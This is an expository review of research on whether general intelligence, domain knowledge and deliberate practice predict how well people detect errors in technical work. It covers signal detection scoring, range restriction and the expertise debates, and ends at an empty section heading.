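# General Intelligence and Domain Expertise as Predictors of Skill at Detecting Errors

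## What do intelligence, expertise and error detection mean, and how are they measured?

Error detection in technical work means finding the mistakes in something that already exists, such as a program, a company's accounts, the reading of a medical scan, a proof or a research paper. Some people catch mistakes that their colleagues miss, and the usual explanations are general intelligence, knowledge of the field, and practice with feedback. The reasons matter more now that AI systems produce code, proofs and whole research papers faster than people can check them. Some propose recruiting more intelligent people to do the checking or, more ambitiously, raising human intelligence. A good deal of the evidence on how much this would improve checking comes from older studies of people checking other people's work. Those studies use a few terms and statistics that are easy to misread.

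### Intelligence, knowledge and expertise

People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, even when the tests look nothing alike. General intelligence, or g, is what the different tests measure in common. *Domain-General Models of Expertise* (Hambrick, Burgoyne and Oswald, 2019) uses the psychologist Linda Gottfredson's definition, "a very general mental capability" that covers reasoning, planning, solving problems and learning quickly. Psychologists usually report it as IQ, on a scale with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15 points. The standard deviation measures how spread out the scores are, and on a bell-shaped curve about two-thirds of people score within one standard deviation of the average. An IQ of 115 is one standard deviation above average and higher than about 84% of people's scores, while 130 is two above and higher than about 98%. Only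 about one person in 740 scores 145 or more, which is three standard deviations above average, so a difference of a few standard deviations in intelligence is very large.

Two narrower abilities come up often in studies of checking. Fluid reasoning is the ability to solve new problems that do not depend on learned knowledge. The standard test is Raven's Progressive Matrices, in which the test-taker works out which piece completes a pattern. Working memory capacity is how much a person can hold in mind while processing something else, and a typical test asks people to remember a list while they do arithmetic. Either ability might help people find errors. For example, a reader checking whether the ninth step of a proof contradicts the second has to keep one in mind while working through the other. But the two abilities are not cleanly separate causes. Hambrick and colleagues note that scores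 on such tests correlate positively, sometimes almost perfectly once researchers correct for measurement error, so a study that finds an effect of working memory and one that finds an effect of IQ may have measured much the same thing.

Domain knowledge is the learned facts, categories and patterns of a particular field, such as a chest radiologist's familiarity with the many ways a healthy lung can look. Researchers usually measure it with a written test. Expertise is reliably superior performance on the field's own tasks. Hambrick and colleagues hold that researchers must establish expertise by measuring performance, since a good reputation does not guarantee it. Years of experience do not guarantee it either. Researchers often use them as a substitute for measuring skill because they are easy to count, but they measure only exposure. Expertise can also be uneven within one person. Some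 musicians sight-read well but improvise badly, and a person may likewise write excellent code but review it poorly.

Deliberate practice is narrower than experience. It means practice designed to improve performance, with feedback and at the limit of one's ability. A referee who has reported on two hundred papers but never learned which errors she missed has had almost no deliberate practice. Researchers commonly measure it by asking people to estimate their past hours, so the figures include any errors of memory.

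### Scoring a checker

To measure how well someone detects errors, a researcher has to know where the errors are. One way is to insert them, for example by adding twenty bugs to a sound program and counting how many each reviewer reports. The total number of these seeded errors is known and is the same for every reviewer. However, they are limited to errors the researcher can think of. An error inserted at one spot can often be detected by reading that spot, whereas real work also contains delocalised defects, which are visible only when the reader combines information from several places. Participants may also guess that something is wrong, and they may meet far more errors per page than they would at work. If the original contained a genuine mistake that the researcher overlooked, a reviewer who reports it is scored as raising a false alarm.

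Studies can avoid the artificiality of planted errors by using naturally occurring ones, such as bugs that users later reported, accounts that a company later corrected, or tumours that a biopsy later confirmed. But these studies can include only errors that someone has discovered, and nobody knows how many remain. A reviewer who caught eight of the ten known bugs may have caught eight of thirty, and the twenty unknown bugs are probably harder to find.

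The remaining option is to let experts decide what counts as a flaw. In *Does Task Training Really Affect Group Performance?*, Wong and Wilson had 192 information systems students search a software design document for defects, first alone and then in groups of four. Two lecturers reviewed all the defect reports and agreed closely (0.90). Close agreement shows that the judges applied the same standard, but not that the standard was right, since judges with the same training may miss the same flaws. An answer key written by experts also favours checkers who think like those experts, which is a problem in a study comparing expertise with intelligence.

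The share of errors a checker finds is not enough to describe skill, because a checker who flags every line will find them all. Signal detection theory, which psychologists first applied to perception, deals with this by counting false alarms as well as hits. In an example from McMaster University's *Signal Detection Theory Handout*, a radiologist looking for a tumour can score a hit (she reports a tumour that is there), a miss (she fails to report one that is there), a false alarm (she reports one that is not there) or a correct rejection (she reports none and there is none). The hit rate is the share of real errors that a checker flags, and the false-alarm rate is the share of correct items that a checker flags.

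Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, explain the idea behind the scoring. Each item gives the checker some impression of how wrong it looks, and the checker flags it if the impression passes a personal threshold. Flawed items look worse on average, but the two sets of impressions overlap. A lower threshold brings more hits and more false alarms together. The only way to get more hits and fewer false alarms is to have less overlap, which means telling flawed from sound items better. Sensitivity, written d′ ("d-prime"), is the distance between the average impressions of flawed and sound items in standard deviation units:

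d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

Here z turns a proportion into a position on the bell curve, so that z(0.50) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1.

Suppose two checkers each review 200 claims, of which 20 are wrong, and each catches 16 of the errors, a hit rate of 0.80. Checker A also flags 9 of the 180 sound claims, a false-alarm rate of 0.05, while Checker B flags 72, a rate of 0.40. A's sensitivity (d′) is 0.842 − (−1.645), or about 2.5, and B's is 0.842 − (−0.253), or about 1.1. Real errors make up 16 of A's 25 flags but only 16 of B's 88. If B flagged fewer claims to match A's false-alarm rate, with the same sensitivity, B would find only about 29% of the errors. These d′ values also imply that, given one flawed and one sound claim side by side, A would pick out the flawed one about 96% of the time and B about 78%.

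d′ has its own conditions. It is a pure measure of sensitivity only if both sets of impressions follow bell curves with the same spread, and Stanislaw and Todorov consider the equal spread particularly doubtful for some tasks. A perfect score makes the formula break down, since z(1) is infinite, which happens easily when a study has only a handful of seeded errors; researchers then adjust the counts slightly. The bigger obstacle in practice is that d′ needs a countable set of sound items. Individual scans or claims can supply one, but a long design document has no obvious number of places where a reviewer might have complained wrongly. Wong and Wilson therefore also computed "net defects", the true defects minus the false and incomplete reports. That penalises careless flagging, but it does not isolate sensitivity: Stanislaw and Todorov note that even subtracting the false-alarm rate from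 the hit rate leaves skill and readiness to flag mixed together.

### What a correlation says

Most studies of why some checkers do better than others report a correlation, r, which runs from −1 to 1. If the relation is a straight line, people who score one standard deviation higher on the predictor score r standard deviations higher on the outcome, on average. Suppose reviewers find 10 of 20 seeded errors on average, with a standard deviation of 3, and IQ correlates with the number found at r = 0.30. If the group's IQs have the usual standard deviation of 15, a reviewer 15 points above the group's average would be expected to find about 0.9 more errors than average, and one 30 points above about 1.8 more. These estimates apply only within the range of IQs studied. If nobody in the sample had an IQ over 135, the correlation can't reliably predict how someone at 160 would do, because the relation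 might continue, flatten or steepen above 135.

Hambrick and colleagues argue that r, not its square, shows how useful a predictor is. Readers often square a correlation of 0.30 and conclude that it hardly matters because it "explains only 9%" of the differences. Hambrick and colleagues reproduce a table showing that, when 20% of applicants would succeed at a job, an employer who hires the top tenth on a test that correlates 0.30 with success gets 37% who succeed. This gain comes from choosing different people, so it doesn't show that the same people would improve by a corresponding amount if something made them more intelligent.

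Small samples make r imprecise. In one chess study that Hambrick and colleagues cite, IQ correlated 0.35 with chess rating among 90 players, with a plausible range of 0.15 to 0.52. The choice of outcome measure can matter as much as sample size. Among 263 players of the board game Go, fluid reasoning correlated 0.27 on average with choosing good moves in set positions but was not significantly related to rank, although move choice and rank correlated at 0.71. Two careful studies of people who check for errors could disagree in the same way if one measured how many planted errors they caught and the other used their professional standing.

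### What selection does to the numbers

Professional checkers such as radiologists and auditors have passed years of examinations, so their IQs probably vary less than the general population's. This reduced variation, called range restriction, usually weakens the correlation between IQ and other measures. Hambrick and colleagues report that in a set of American military studies covering 23 jobs, aptitude scores had a median correlation of 0.26 with hands-on performance, which rose to 0.38 after correction for range restriction.

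The standard correction is

r_c = r·u / √(1 + r²(u² − 1))

where r is the correlation in the selected group, r_c is the estimate for the unselected population, and u is the population's standard deviation on the predictor divided by the selected group's. (Hunter, Schmidt and Le (2006), in *Implications of Direct and Indirect Range Restriction for Meta-Analysis Methods and Findings*, write it with a capital U and use the small letter for the inverse.) The reasoning behind it is short. Selection on the predictor leaves the slope of the line alone, and also the scatter around it. Widening the predictor's spread by a factor u therefore multiplies the part of the outcome that follows the line by u, which gives r·u on top, and the term underneath is the outcome's new, larger standard deviation.

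If the IQs in a group of reviewers have a standard deviation of 7.5 points, half the population's 15, then u = 2. If IQ correlates with errors found at only r = 0.10 in that group, the corrected correlation is r_c = 0.20 / √1.03, or about 0.20. The correction doubles the correlation but barely changes the predicted gain per IQ point, because 0.10 standard deviations in errors found per 7.5 points is practically the same rate as 0.20 per 15 points. The correction therefore matters a good deal for the claim that intelligence hardly correlates with checking skill, but much less for a forecast of how many more errors a reviewer with ten extra IQ points would find.

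Gross and Fleischman, in *Restriction of Range Corrections When Both Distribution and Selection Assumptions Are Violated*, explain that the formula gives the right answer when the relation is a straight line with even scatter and selection depended on the predictor alone. Most professions do not select on an IQ test alone, but on grades, interviews or examinations that partly reflect intelligence. This is called indirect restriction, and personnel psychologists disagree about how large its effect is. Hunter and colleagues argued that using the direct formula in such cases corrects too little, and estimated that earlier work had understated the link between mental ability and job performance by about 25%. Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection*, concluded that corrections had generally been too large. They calculated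 that picking the top half of applicants directly on a test gives u = 1.67, but picking them on something that correlates 0.50 or less with the test usually gives a u of about 1.1 or lower.

With u = 1.1, the reviewers' correlation of 0.10 becomes 0.11 instead of 0.20. For checkers in highly selective professions, u probably falls between these two cases, since they pass several selection stages in a row, many of which test reasoning. Without IQ scores for the people in a study, though, any value of u is a guess, and a large corrected correlation based on an assumed u deserves suspicion.

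Another distortion arises when a profession selects on ability and knowledge together. If admission depends on the sum of the two scores, a candidate who is weak in one gets in only by being strong in the other, so the two look less related among those admitted than they are among all candidates. Sackett, Lievens and colleagues (2007), in *A cautionary note on the effects of range restriction on predictor intercorrelations*, simulated this by keeping the top half of cases on the sum of two scores. A true correlation of 0.50 fell to 0.05, and a true correlation of zero became −0.47. They found the same pattern among 1,787 Belgian medical and dental students who had passed an entrance examination that included a reasoning test and a science test. Reasoning and science knowledge correlated at 0.13 among those admitted. Correcting for the way the examination had combined the scores raised the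 figure to 0.46, while the usual direct formula would have given 0.16.

Working auditors, radiologists and referees have been selected in much the same way. In a sample of them, intelligence and domain knowledge may look almost unrelated, and a researcher could wrongly conclude that intelligence does not help people learn the field. The researcher would then rule out mediation, an effect of intelligence on error detection that works through knowledge, because of a correlation that the hiring rule had weakened.

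Studying only the very best performers runs the same risk. Güllich, Barth and colleagues (2025), in *Recent discoveries on the acquisition of the highest levels of human performance*, reviewed top performers in fields such as science, music, sport and chess, and concluded that at the highest adult levels, those who had done better early on tended to reach lower peaks. Michel Nivard, quoted by the Danish blog Punditokraterne in *Selektions bias* (2025), answered that early and adult performance are positively correlated in the population, and that looking only at people who reached elite status reverses the sign. Comparing only a firm's star reviewers to see whether the brighter ones find more errors would be open to the same objection.

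## Does intelligence still matter once people have domain knowledge?

Psychologists in this debate agree that knowing a field makes people better at working in it, but they disagree about how much intelligence adds among people who already have the knowledge. Most of the evidence comes from games, music, sport and ordinary jobs. Only one study in this section, a small test on schoolchildren, tested whether people could find mistakes, so applying these findings to auditors or code reviewers is an inference. The studies are still useful because many of them measure ability, knowledge and performance in the same people.

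### What the hypotheses predict

The additive and circumvention-of-limits hypotheses both predict that people perform better as they gain domain knowledge, whether their general ability is high or low. According to the additive hypothesis, higher ability helps experts as much as it helps novices. According to the circumvention-of-limits hypothesis, the gap between people of high and low ability shrinks as knowledge grows, because experts no longer need the ability that novices rely on.

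The circumvention hypothesis comes largely from the psychologist Anders Ericsson, who also developed the idea of deliberate practice. Glavaš, Pandžić and Domijan (2023), in *The role of working memory capacity in soccer tactical decision making*, cite his claim with Neil Charness that people can learn, through long practice, to get round the usual limits of working memory. On this account, experts learn to store incoming information directly in long-term memory, organised so that they can retrieve it at once, and it then takes up little working memory.

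Hahn and Kellogg (2018), in *Understanding How Working Memory Capacity and Domain-Specific Knowledge Influence Memory Performance*, describe a further possibility, the rich-get-richer hypothesis, in which the lines spread apart because people with more working memory make better use of what they know. All these predictions fit into one equation:

performance = a + b·K + c·A + d·(K × A)

One more unit of ability (A) raises predicted skill at detecting errors by c + d·K, where K is knowledge. If d is zero, the gap in skill between people of higher and lower ability stays the same as knowledge increases. If d is positive, the gap widens, and if d is negative, it narrows. Ability becomes irrelevant only if c + d·K falls to about zero at a level of knowledge that real experts reach. A slightly negative d means only that ability matters a bit less for experts.

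### Evidence that knowledge makes up for ability

William Chase and Herbert Simon's 1973 chess experiments gave the circumvention idea much of its appeal. They showed a master, a good club player and a beginner a chess position for five seconds, then asked each to rebuild it from memory. With positions from real games, the master replaced about 16 pieces, the club player about 8 and the beginner about 4. When Chase and Simon scattered the pieces at random, the master's advantage disappeared. He evidently had an ordinary memory and a large stock of familiar patterns. But the experiment had three players and no ability test, so we can't tell from it whether a more intelligent master would have done better.

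Schneider, Korkel and Weinert (1989), in *Domain-Specific Knowledge and Memory Performance*, measured both domain knowledge and ability. They gave 576 German schoolchildren a 13-question quiz on football (soccer) and classed those who got at least eight right as experts, a much lower bar than the word usually implies. They also split the children at the median on a test of verbal aptitude. The children heard and read a story about a football match and answered questions on it about 15 minutes later. Some questions tested whether they had noticed contradictions the researchers had planted, such as a player who is fast at the start and later slow and sluggish. The table gives the average number detected, out of three.

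| School grade | Experts, high aptitude | Experts, low aptitude | Novices, high aptitude | Novices, low aptitude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Third | 0.22 | 0.29 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Fifth | 1.16 | 0.92 | 0.56 | 0.29 |
| Seventh | 1.50 | 1.11 | 0.88 | 0.77 |

In every grade, low-aptitude experts caught more contradictions than high-aptitude novices. Schneider and colleagues conclude that rich domain knowledge can compensate for low aptitude, and that high-aptitude and low-aptitude experts did not differ. The second conclusion fits their memory questions better than it fits the contradictions. Among seventh graders, aptitude significantly affected how many contradictions the children caught. The gap between high- and low-aptitude children was 0.39 contradictions among experts, about half a standard deviation, and 0.11 among novices. If anything, aptitude mattered more among the experts, but with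 only three contradictions to find, I wouldn't rely on the difference between the two gaps.

Football knowledge helped even though a careful reader who had never watched a match could notice that a fast player had become slow. Perhaps children who knew the game could follow the story easily and had attention left to notice contradictions.

In a second experiment, Schneider and colleagues tested 185 children on their recall of the story without the contradictions. Knowledge usually accounted for more than 25% of the differences between children, and aptitude typically for 1% to 3%. But the researchers were reluctant to generalise, because the story was simple enough for third graders to read. They suggested that general ability matters more when the task is harder and children know less about the subject. In an earlier study they cited, fifth graders read about robots, which even the good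 learners probably knew little about, and the high-aptitude children were clearly better at drawing inferences.

The type of task also matters. In *Expertise, Aptitude, and Strategic Remembering* (Schneider and Bjorklund, 1992), second and fourth graders sorted and then recalled lists of items, some of them related to football. This time, the high-IQ children recalled more even among the football experts. Low-IQ experts did about as well as high-IQ novices, so knowledge compensated for lower IQ but did not eliminate its effect.

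### Evidence that ability keeps adding

Studies of adults more often support the additive hypothesis. David Hambrick and Randall Engle (2002) had people listen to fictional radio broadcasts of baseball games and then tested their memory of the events. Baseball knowledge helped a lot, and working memory capacity also helped, including among the most knowledgeable listeners. This counts against the circumvention hypothesis, but later researchers disagree on which other hypothesis it supports. Hahn and Kellogg cite it for the rich-get-richer hypothesis, because working memory helped the knowledgeable listeners most, while Glavaš and colleagues classify it as additive.

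Hahn and Kellogg tried to reproduce this finding with television footage. Of 290 students who had taken a baseball quiz, 70 were recruited to watch half-innings of two World Series games and describe what had happened. During one of the two descriptions, the students also had to hold six-digit numbers in mind. Knowledge and working memory capacity had separate, additive effects, and holding the digits hurt recall at every level of baseball knowledge. The digit task is useful evidence because it experimentally reduced the working memory students had available, instead of only comparing people who had more or less of it.

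Elizabeth Meinz and Hambrick found much the same in music and cards. Among 57 pianists, estimated deliberate practice accounted for 45% of the differences in sight-reading, and working memory capacity accounted for a further 7.4%. Among 155 students with varying experience of Texas Hold 'em, poker knowledge accounted on average for about 36% of the differences in skills such as judging the strength of a hand, and working memory accounted for another 7%. The benefit of working memory did not shrink in either study as practice or knowledge grew.

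Percentages of variance make the smaller factor look less important than it is because they are based on squared correlations. Practice and working memory were almost unrelated among the pianists, so the percentages are easy to convert into differences in skill. A pianist one standard deviation higher in working memory would sight-read about 0.27 standard deviations better, compared with 0.67 for one standard deviation more practice. Practice is therefore about two and a half times as important as working memory, not six times.

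In *Limits on the Predictive Power of Domain-Specific Experience and Knowledge*, Hambrick and Meinz (2011) concluded that working memory capacity predicts performance even among people with extensive experience and knowledge. But some of the evidence comes from students who play poker, and they are hardly experts. Ericsson also objected that such studies define deliberate practice too loosely, since many of the hours people spend playing the piano are not designed to improve their skill.

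Glavaš and colleagues designed their study with this objection in mind. They tested 42 professional footballers, most of whom had trained in elite academies from the age of seven, along with 46 amateurs and 41 recreational players. Each player watched short clips from real matches and chose the better of two options for the man with the ball. The professionals chose correctly 89% of the time, compared with 85% for the others, and they also decided faster. Players with more working memory decided faster at every level of expertise. The researchers did not detect a difference in this benefit between levels, but a small sample could miss one, so they also calculated how probable the data were with and without such a difference. The data were about 7 to 18 times more probable without it.

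For most checking, accuracy matters more than speed. In their discussion, Glavaš and colleagues credit working memory with better accuracy in both versions of the task, but their analysis found this only when a recorded voice was reading out distracting words. In quiet conditions, players with more working memory were faster but no more accurate. Untimed document review is probably closer to the quiet condition, so this study is weaker support for additive effects in checking than it first appears.

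### Does the link fade as skill grows?

Chess has the largest body of data on this. Burgoyne, Sala and colleagues (2016), in *The relationship between cognitive ability and chess skill*, combined 19 studies and found that chess skill correlated 0.24 with fluid reasoning, 0.25 with short-term memory, 0.24 with processing speed, 0.35 with numerical ability and 0.13 with visuospatial ability. The correlation with fluid reasoning was higher among unranked players (0.33) than among ranked ones (0.10), according to the corrected figures that Hambrick and colleagues give.

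The lower correlation among ranked players looks like circumvention, but there are other explanations. Nearly all the ranked players were adults and nearly all the unranked ones were young, and skill was measured by tournament ratings in the first group and chess tests in the second. Range restriction could also have lowered the correlation. Suppose each IQ point adds 2 rating points for everyone, and everything else that affects ratings adds scatter with a standard deviation of 90 points. In a group whose IQs have a standard deviation of 15, IQ and rating will correlate at 0.32. If the weaker reasoners have dropped out and the standard deviation is 7.5, the correlation will be 0.16, even though an IQ point is worth the same in both groups. A lower correlation is therefore poor evidence that expertise makes ability matter less.

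Studies that directly test the interaction avoid this problem, and a few support circumvention. Hambrick and co-workers had 67 people with widely varying knowledge of geology map the bedrock of an area from its visible outcrops. Visuospatial ability predicted the accuracy of their maps only among those who knew less geology. In a study of 50 pilots, working memory predicted awareness of the flight situation only among those who lacked specialised aviation memory skills.

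Hambrick and his co-workers suggested that which pattern appears depends on the kind of task. Rocks don't change, so a geologist can use knowledge to organise what is there, whereas a player has to keep track of a ball game as it changes. If they are right, circumvention should be more likely in checking than in sport, because a reviewer can reread a page. However, they proposed this explanation after seeing the results, and it doesn't fit the pilots' task well, since a flight changes all the time. Checking an unchanging document can also demand a lot of working memory if a reviewer can spot the error only by remembering what was on page 3.

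Hambrick and colleagues counted 15 studies that could show whether expertise weakens the effect of ability. Three showed that it does, ten did not, and two were mixed or unclear. The count isn't decisive, because some of the ten were too small to detect the effect. One of them compared surgeons on a simulated operation. Spatial ability correlated with skill at 0.39 among 48 inexperienced surgeons and at 0.02 among 45 experienced ones. This fits the idea that expertise weakens the effect of ability, but the study was counted among the ten because the difference narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.067). Hambrick and colleagues say that little can be concluded from the expertise studies, and they put more trust in the large studies of job performance.

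In records of about 16,000 American civilian workers, general ability still correlated at 0.20 with supervisors' ratings among people with more than ten years in the job. Hambrick and colleagues reanalysed data on 10,088 American military personnel in 31 jobs who had taken hands-on tests of their work. Aptitude correlated with test scores at 0.34 in the first year of service, 0.21 in the second, 0.19 in the third and 0.22 after that.

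They then fitted the kind of equation given above, with experience (on a logarithmic scale) in place of knowledge. At average experience, performance was 0.21 standard deviations higher for each standard deviation of aptitude. Each additional standard deviation of experience reduced that difference by 0.023. At that rate, the advantage of higher aptitude would disappear only about nine standard deviations above average experience, a level no one reaches. The main weakness here is that time served is a crude measure of knowledge, and few soldiers with three years' service are experts in the sense of the chess and music research.

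### Ability that works through knowledge

If intelligent people learn a field faster, and that knowledge makes them good at the job, then intelligence matters a great deal, but a researcher who compared equally knowledgeable people would find that it hardly mattered. This pattern, in which intelligence affects performance through knowledge, is called mediation. Aptitude tests do predict learning, as scores on military aptitude batteries correlate at about 0.50 with performance in job training, according to Hambrick and colleagues.

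Researchers represent mediation with a path model, a diagram in which arrows run from causes to effects. The value on each arrow is the number of standard deviations the effect changes when the cause rises by one and the other causes stay the same. Frank Schmidt, John Hunter and Alice Outerbridge (1986) fitted such a model to data on soldiers, in which ability and experience affect job knowledge and all three affect performance. Tubbs (1992), in *The Effect of Experience on the Auditor's Organization and Amount of Knowledge*, reports that job knowledge was the strongest determinant of performance, and experience was the strongest determinant of job knowledge. Ability also contributed to knowledge, and the two correlated at 0.46.

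With 0.46 as the path from ability to knowledge, suppose for illustration that the path from knowledge to performance is 0.6 and the direct path from ability to performance is 0.1. The indirect effect is then 0.46 × 0.6, or about 0.28, and the total effect is about 0.38. About three-quarters of the benefit of ability would run through knowledge. Among people with the same knowledge, only the direct effect of 0.1 would remain.

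In Schneider and colleagues' football study, high-aptitude and low-aptitude experts scored about the same on the football quiz, roughly 10 out of 13. Comparing them therefore shows whether aptitude helps people who are equally knowledgeable, but leaves out any help it gave some children in learning about football. An employer choosing between two beginners wants to know which will be better in five years, so the total effect of aptitude matters, including its effect on learning. For someone who has already learned the field, the direct effect, with knowledge held equal, is most of what remains, unless there is a good deal more to learn.

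Path models assume the direction of cause and effect, which correlations alone can't confirm. Measurement can also distort the estimates. A written knowledge test partly measures reading skill, as an aptitude test does, and this would exaggerate the path from ability to knowledge. If the knowledge test misses some of what people know, the direct effect of ability will look too large, because it will include some of the effect of the unmeasured knowledge. The direct and indirect shares are therefore less precise than their decimal places suggest.

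When researchers measure both knowledge and intelligence, knowledge is often the better predictor. In a study of 428 people, including physicians and sports trainers, who judged the risk of a knee-ligament injury, knowledge of such injuries correlated with performance at 0.59, while two measures of cognitive ability had no significant effect. This is one of the few studies here that resembles checking for errors, since the task was to spot a problem. In a 2001 meta-analysis of the tests that American graduate schools use for admission, Nathan Kuncel and colleagues estimated that the general test correlated at 0.10 with later research productivity and the subject test at 0.21. The gap was much narrower for citations, at 0.20 against 0.24.

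### How well do ability tests predict job performance?

Much of the case for intelligence at work rests on the correlation between general mental ability and job performance, and estimates of that correlation have fallen. In their 1998 review of hiring methods, Schmidt and Hunter put it at 0.51 after correcting for range restriction and unreliable performance ratings. Sackett and colleagues argued in 2022 that earlier researchers had corrected too much, and their reanalysis put it at 0.31, below the figures for structured interviews (0.42) and tests of job knowledge (0.40).

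The argument is mostly about studies that test people who already hold the job. Sackett and colleagues held that these workers had not been hired using the test being studied, so their range of ability was probably only a little narrower than the applicants'. They concluded that researchers should normally leave the correlation uncorrected. In-Sue Oh, Huy Le and Philip Roth replied in 2023 that making no correction also requires an assumption. Workers have passed some kind of selection, and the weakest may have left. Without applicants' scores, neither side can settle how much narrowing there was, and I think the older data allow a range of answers.

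A 2024 meta-analysis by Sackett and different colleagues avoids some of this by using research done since 2000, covering about 40,000 workers. The average correlation was 0.16 before corrections and 0.22 after. If finding errors followed the same pattern as average job performance, the choice of estimate would matter a good deal. In the earlier example of reviewers who find 10 of 20 seeded errors on average, with a standard deviation of 3, an extra 15 IQ points would go with about 1.5 more errors found at a correlation of 0.51, and about 0.7 more at 0.22.

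Most of these correlations, however, use supervisors' ratings to measure performance, and a supervisor may never learn which errors an employee missed. Scores on samples of the actual work are closer to a count of errors found. Among soldiers in four jobs with up to five years' experience, aptitude correlated 0.38 to 0.42 with work-sample scores and 0.18 to 0.36 with supervisors' ratings. The low recent estimates may therefore understate how much ability contributes to tasks with countable results. But the soldiers were cooks, supply specialists, and tank crewmen and repairmen, and none had spent years learning to read chest scans or proofs.

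## When does experience turn into skill at finding errors?

The military data showed that time in a job is a crude measure of knowledge, and it may be even cruder for people who check other people's work. Someone can review programs or accounts for twenty years and improve only in the first two. Most of the research on why this happens either builds on Anders Ericsson's idea of deliberate practice or challenges it.

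### Ericsson's account

In 1993 Ericsson, Ralf Krampe and Clemens Tesch-Römer asked violinists at a music academy how many hours they had practised alone each year of their musical careers. By the age of 20 the best violinists had averaged more than 10,000 hours, the good ones about 7,800 and the least accomplished group about 4,600. The researchers concluded that practice largely accounts for differences in final performance, and that this explanation did not require inborn talent to be scarce.

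Ericsson and Harwell (2019), in *Deliberate Practice and Proposed Limits on the Effects of Practice*, reserve the term "deliberate practice" for training in which a qualified teacher assesses one learner and picks something that learner could improve before the next lesson. The learner must be able to imagine the goal, such as how a passage ought to sound, get immediate feedback on each attempt, and be able to try again until the attempt comes close to the goal. They use other terms for activities that don't meet all these conditions. A chess player who studies alone, with clear goals but no regular coach, is doing purposeful practice, and a football team training together under a coach is doing structured practice. Naïve practice is simply doing the activity, which in a profession means doing one's job.

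By this standard, a code reviewer with fifteen years' experience may have had no deliberate practice. To give her some, a senior colleague would have to notice that she misses, for example, date-handling errors, then repeatedly give her programs that contain them and show her what she missed after each one.

Extra hours of practice can add little skill. Ericsson and Harwell cite a comparison of expert pianists in which the older professionals had accumulated about 58,000 hours of solitary practice and the younger ones about 18,000, but the older group played no better. After leaving the academy, the older pianists had mostly practised to keep the skill they already had. When researchers filmed children aged seven to nine practising alone, the children could not recognise their own mistakes, so they played the piece through a few times and barely improved. A checker working alone has the same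 difficulty, because rereading a document gives no feedback about a kind of error she can't see.

### How much does practice explain?

In *Deliberate Practice and Performance*, Macnamara, Hambrick and Oswald (2014) combined 88 studies that measured both accumulated practice and performance. They counted as practice any structured activity intended to improve performance, whether or not a teacher had designed it. They later published corrected figures, which also appear in *Is the Deliberate Practice View Defensible?* (Hambrick, Macnamara and Oswald, 2020). The table gives the percentage of the variation in performance that practice explained.

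| Field | Correlations combined (2014) | Participants (2014) | Explained, 2014 | Explained, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Games | 11 | 1,291 | 26% | 24% |
| Music | 28 | 1,259 | 21% | 23% |
| Sports | 60 | 2,633 | 18% | 20% |
| Education | 51 | 5,631 | 4% | 5% |
| Professions | 7 | 321 | less than 1% | 1% |
| All | 157 | 11,135 | 12% | 14% |

These percentages are squared correlations, and the corrected overall figure of 14% corresponds to a correlation of 0.38.

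The figure for professions matters most for checkers, but it is the least certain. The 2014 correlation between practice and professional performance was 0.05 (p = 0.62), which implies a plausible range of roughly −0.15 to 0.25. The top of that range is about as high as recent estimates of the correlation between general mental ability and job performance. Seven correlations are too few to show that practice is useless in professional work.

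The result also depended on how researchers measured practice and performance. In the 2014 figures, practice explained 20% of the differences in performance when researchers interviewed people about their past practice and 5% when people kept logs. Successful performers may overestimate how much they practised. But no logs cover an expert's whole career, and a log of recent practice may miss the hours that mattered. Practice explained 26% when researchers compared groups, such as amateurs and professionals, and 8% when they used standardised objective scores.

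Ericsson thought that much of what Macnamara and colleagues had counted was not deliberate practice. Some of the studies measured hours that nursing students spent in lectures and seminars. Another, of athletes, included time spent watching the sport on television. State-level athletes had watched nearly twice as much as international athletes, but the international athletes had spent eight times as many hours in individual sessions with a coach. Adding the two activities hides the difference that Ericsson's theory predicts. Ericsson (2016) also complained that a later meta-analysis of sport had left out two studies in which coach-led individual training correlated at about 0.9 with whether an athlete competed at international or national level. But correlations tend to be high when studies compare groups at different levels, as the 26% and 8% above suggest.

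Ericsson and Harwell then reanalysed the 2014 data, keeping only 14 correlations that met their criteria. Practice now explained 29% of the differences, or 61% after a correction for unreliable measurement. People misremember their hours, and random error in either measure weakens a correlation. The standard correction is

r_c = r / √(r_xx · r_yy)

where r_xx and r_yy are the reliabilities of the two measures, on a scale where 1 means no random error. The observed correlation was 0.54. Ericsson and Harwell assumed a reliability of 0.60 for practice and 0.80 for performance, which gives 0.54 / √0.48, or 0.78, and squaring that gives 61%. Hambrick and colleagues pointed out that Ericsson had earlier put the reliability of practice estimates at 0.80 or above. With 0.80 for both measures, the correlation comes to 0.68 and the share to 46%. The choice of one assumed number therefore decides whether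 practice explains most of the differences.

Hambrick and colleagues also accuse Ericsson of changing his criteria. In an earlier commentary, he had rejected 87 of the 88 studies, including some of his own that he had used as evidence for deliberate practice. Seven of the eight correlations that he and Harwell later classed as deliberate practice came from those rejected studies. Ericsson and Harwell's reanalysis also gave little support to the idea that a teacher is essential, since the correlation with performance was 0.56 for deliberate practice and 0.51 for purposeful practice. With only eight correlations in one group and six in the other, the comparison could easily miss a real difference.

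Macnamara and Maitra (2019), in *The role of deliberate practice in expert performance*, repeated the original violinist study with a double-blind procedure and did not reproduce its core result. Another reanalysis of the 2014 data, by Miller and colleagues, separated studies that explicitly estimated deliberate practice from those that did not, and found correlations of 0.40 in the first group and 0.21 in the second. Hambrick and colleagues replied that several studies in the first group did not meet Miller's own rule.

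All these figures describe differences between people. Training can improve everyone a lot and still explain little of why one person is better than another. In an early study that Ericsson worked on, a college student went from remembering 7 random digits to 79 after more than 200 hours of training. If every student had trained for 200 hours, training time would have explained none of the differences between them, even though it produced nearly all of their skill. So a low percentage for professions doesn't show that training code reviewers or auditors would be a waste of time.

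The two camps disagree less than they seem to on the narrower question of whether years on the job make a good checker. Ericsson expected little from just doing the job, and Hambrick and colleagues doubt that practice of any kind explains most of the differences between people. Some jobs, however, do seem to teach people as they work. In a study of insurance salespeople that Hambrick and colleagues cite, sales performance correlated at 0.37 with the number of cases handled but only 0.13 with accumulated deliberate practice. Salespeople usually find out quickly whether a customer has bought the policy, but checkers rarely learn the result of their work so directly.

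### When can experience be trusted?

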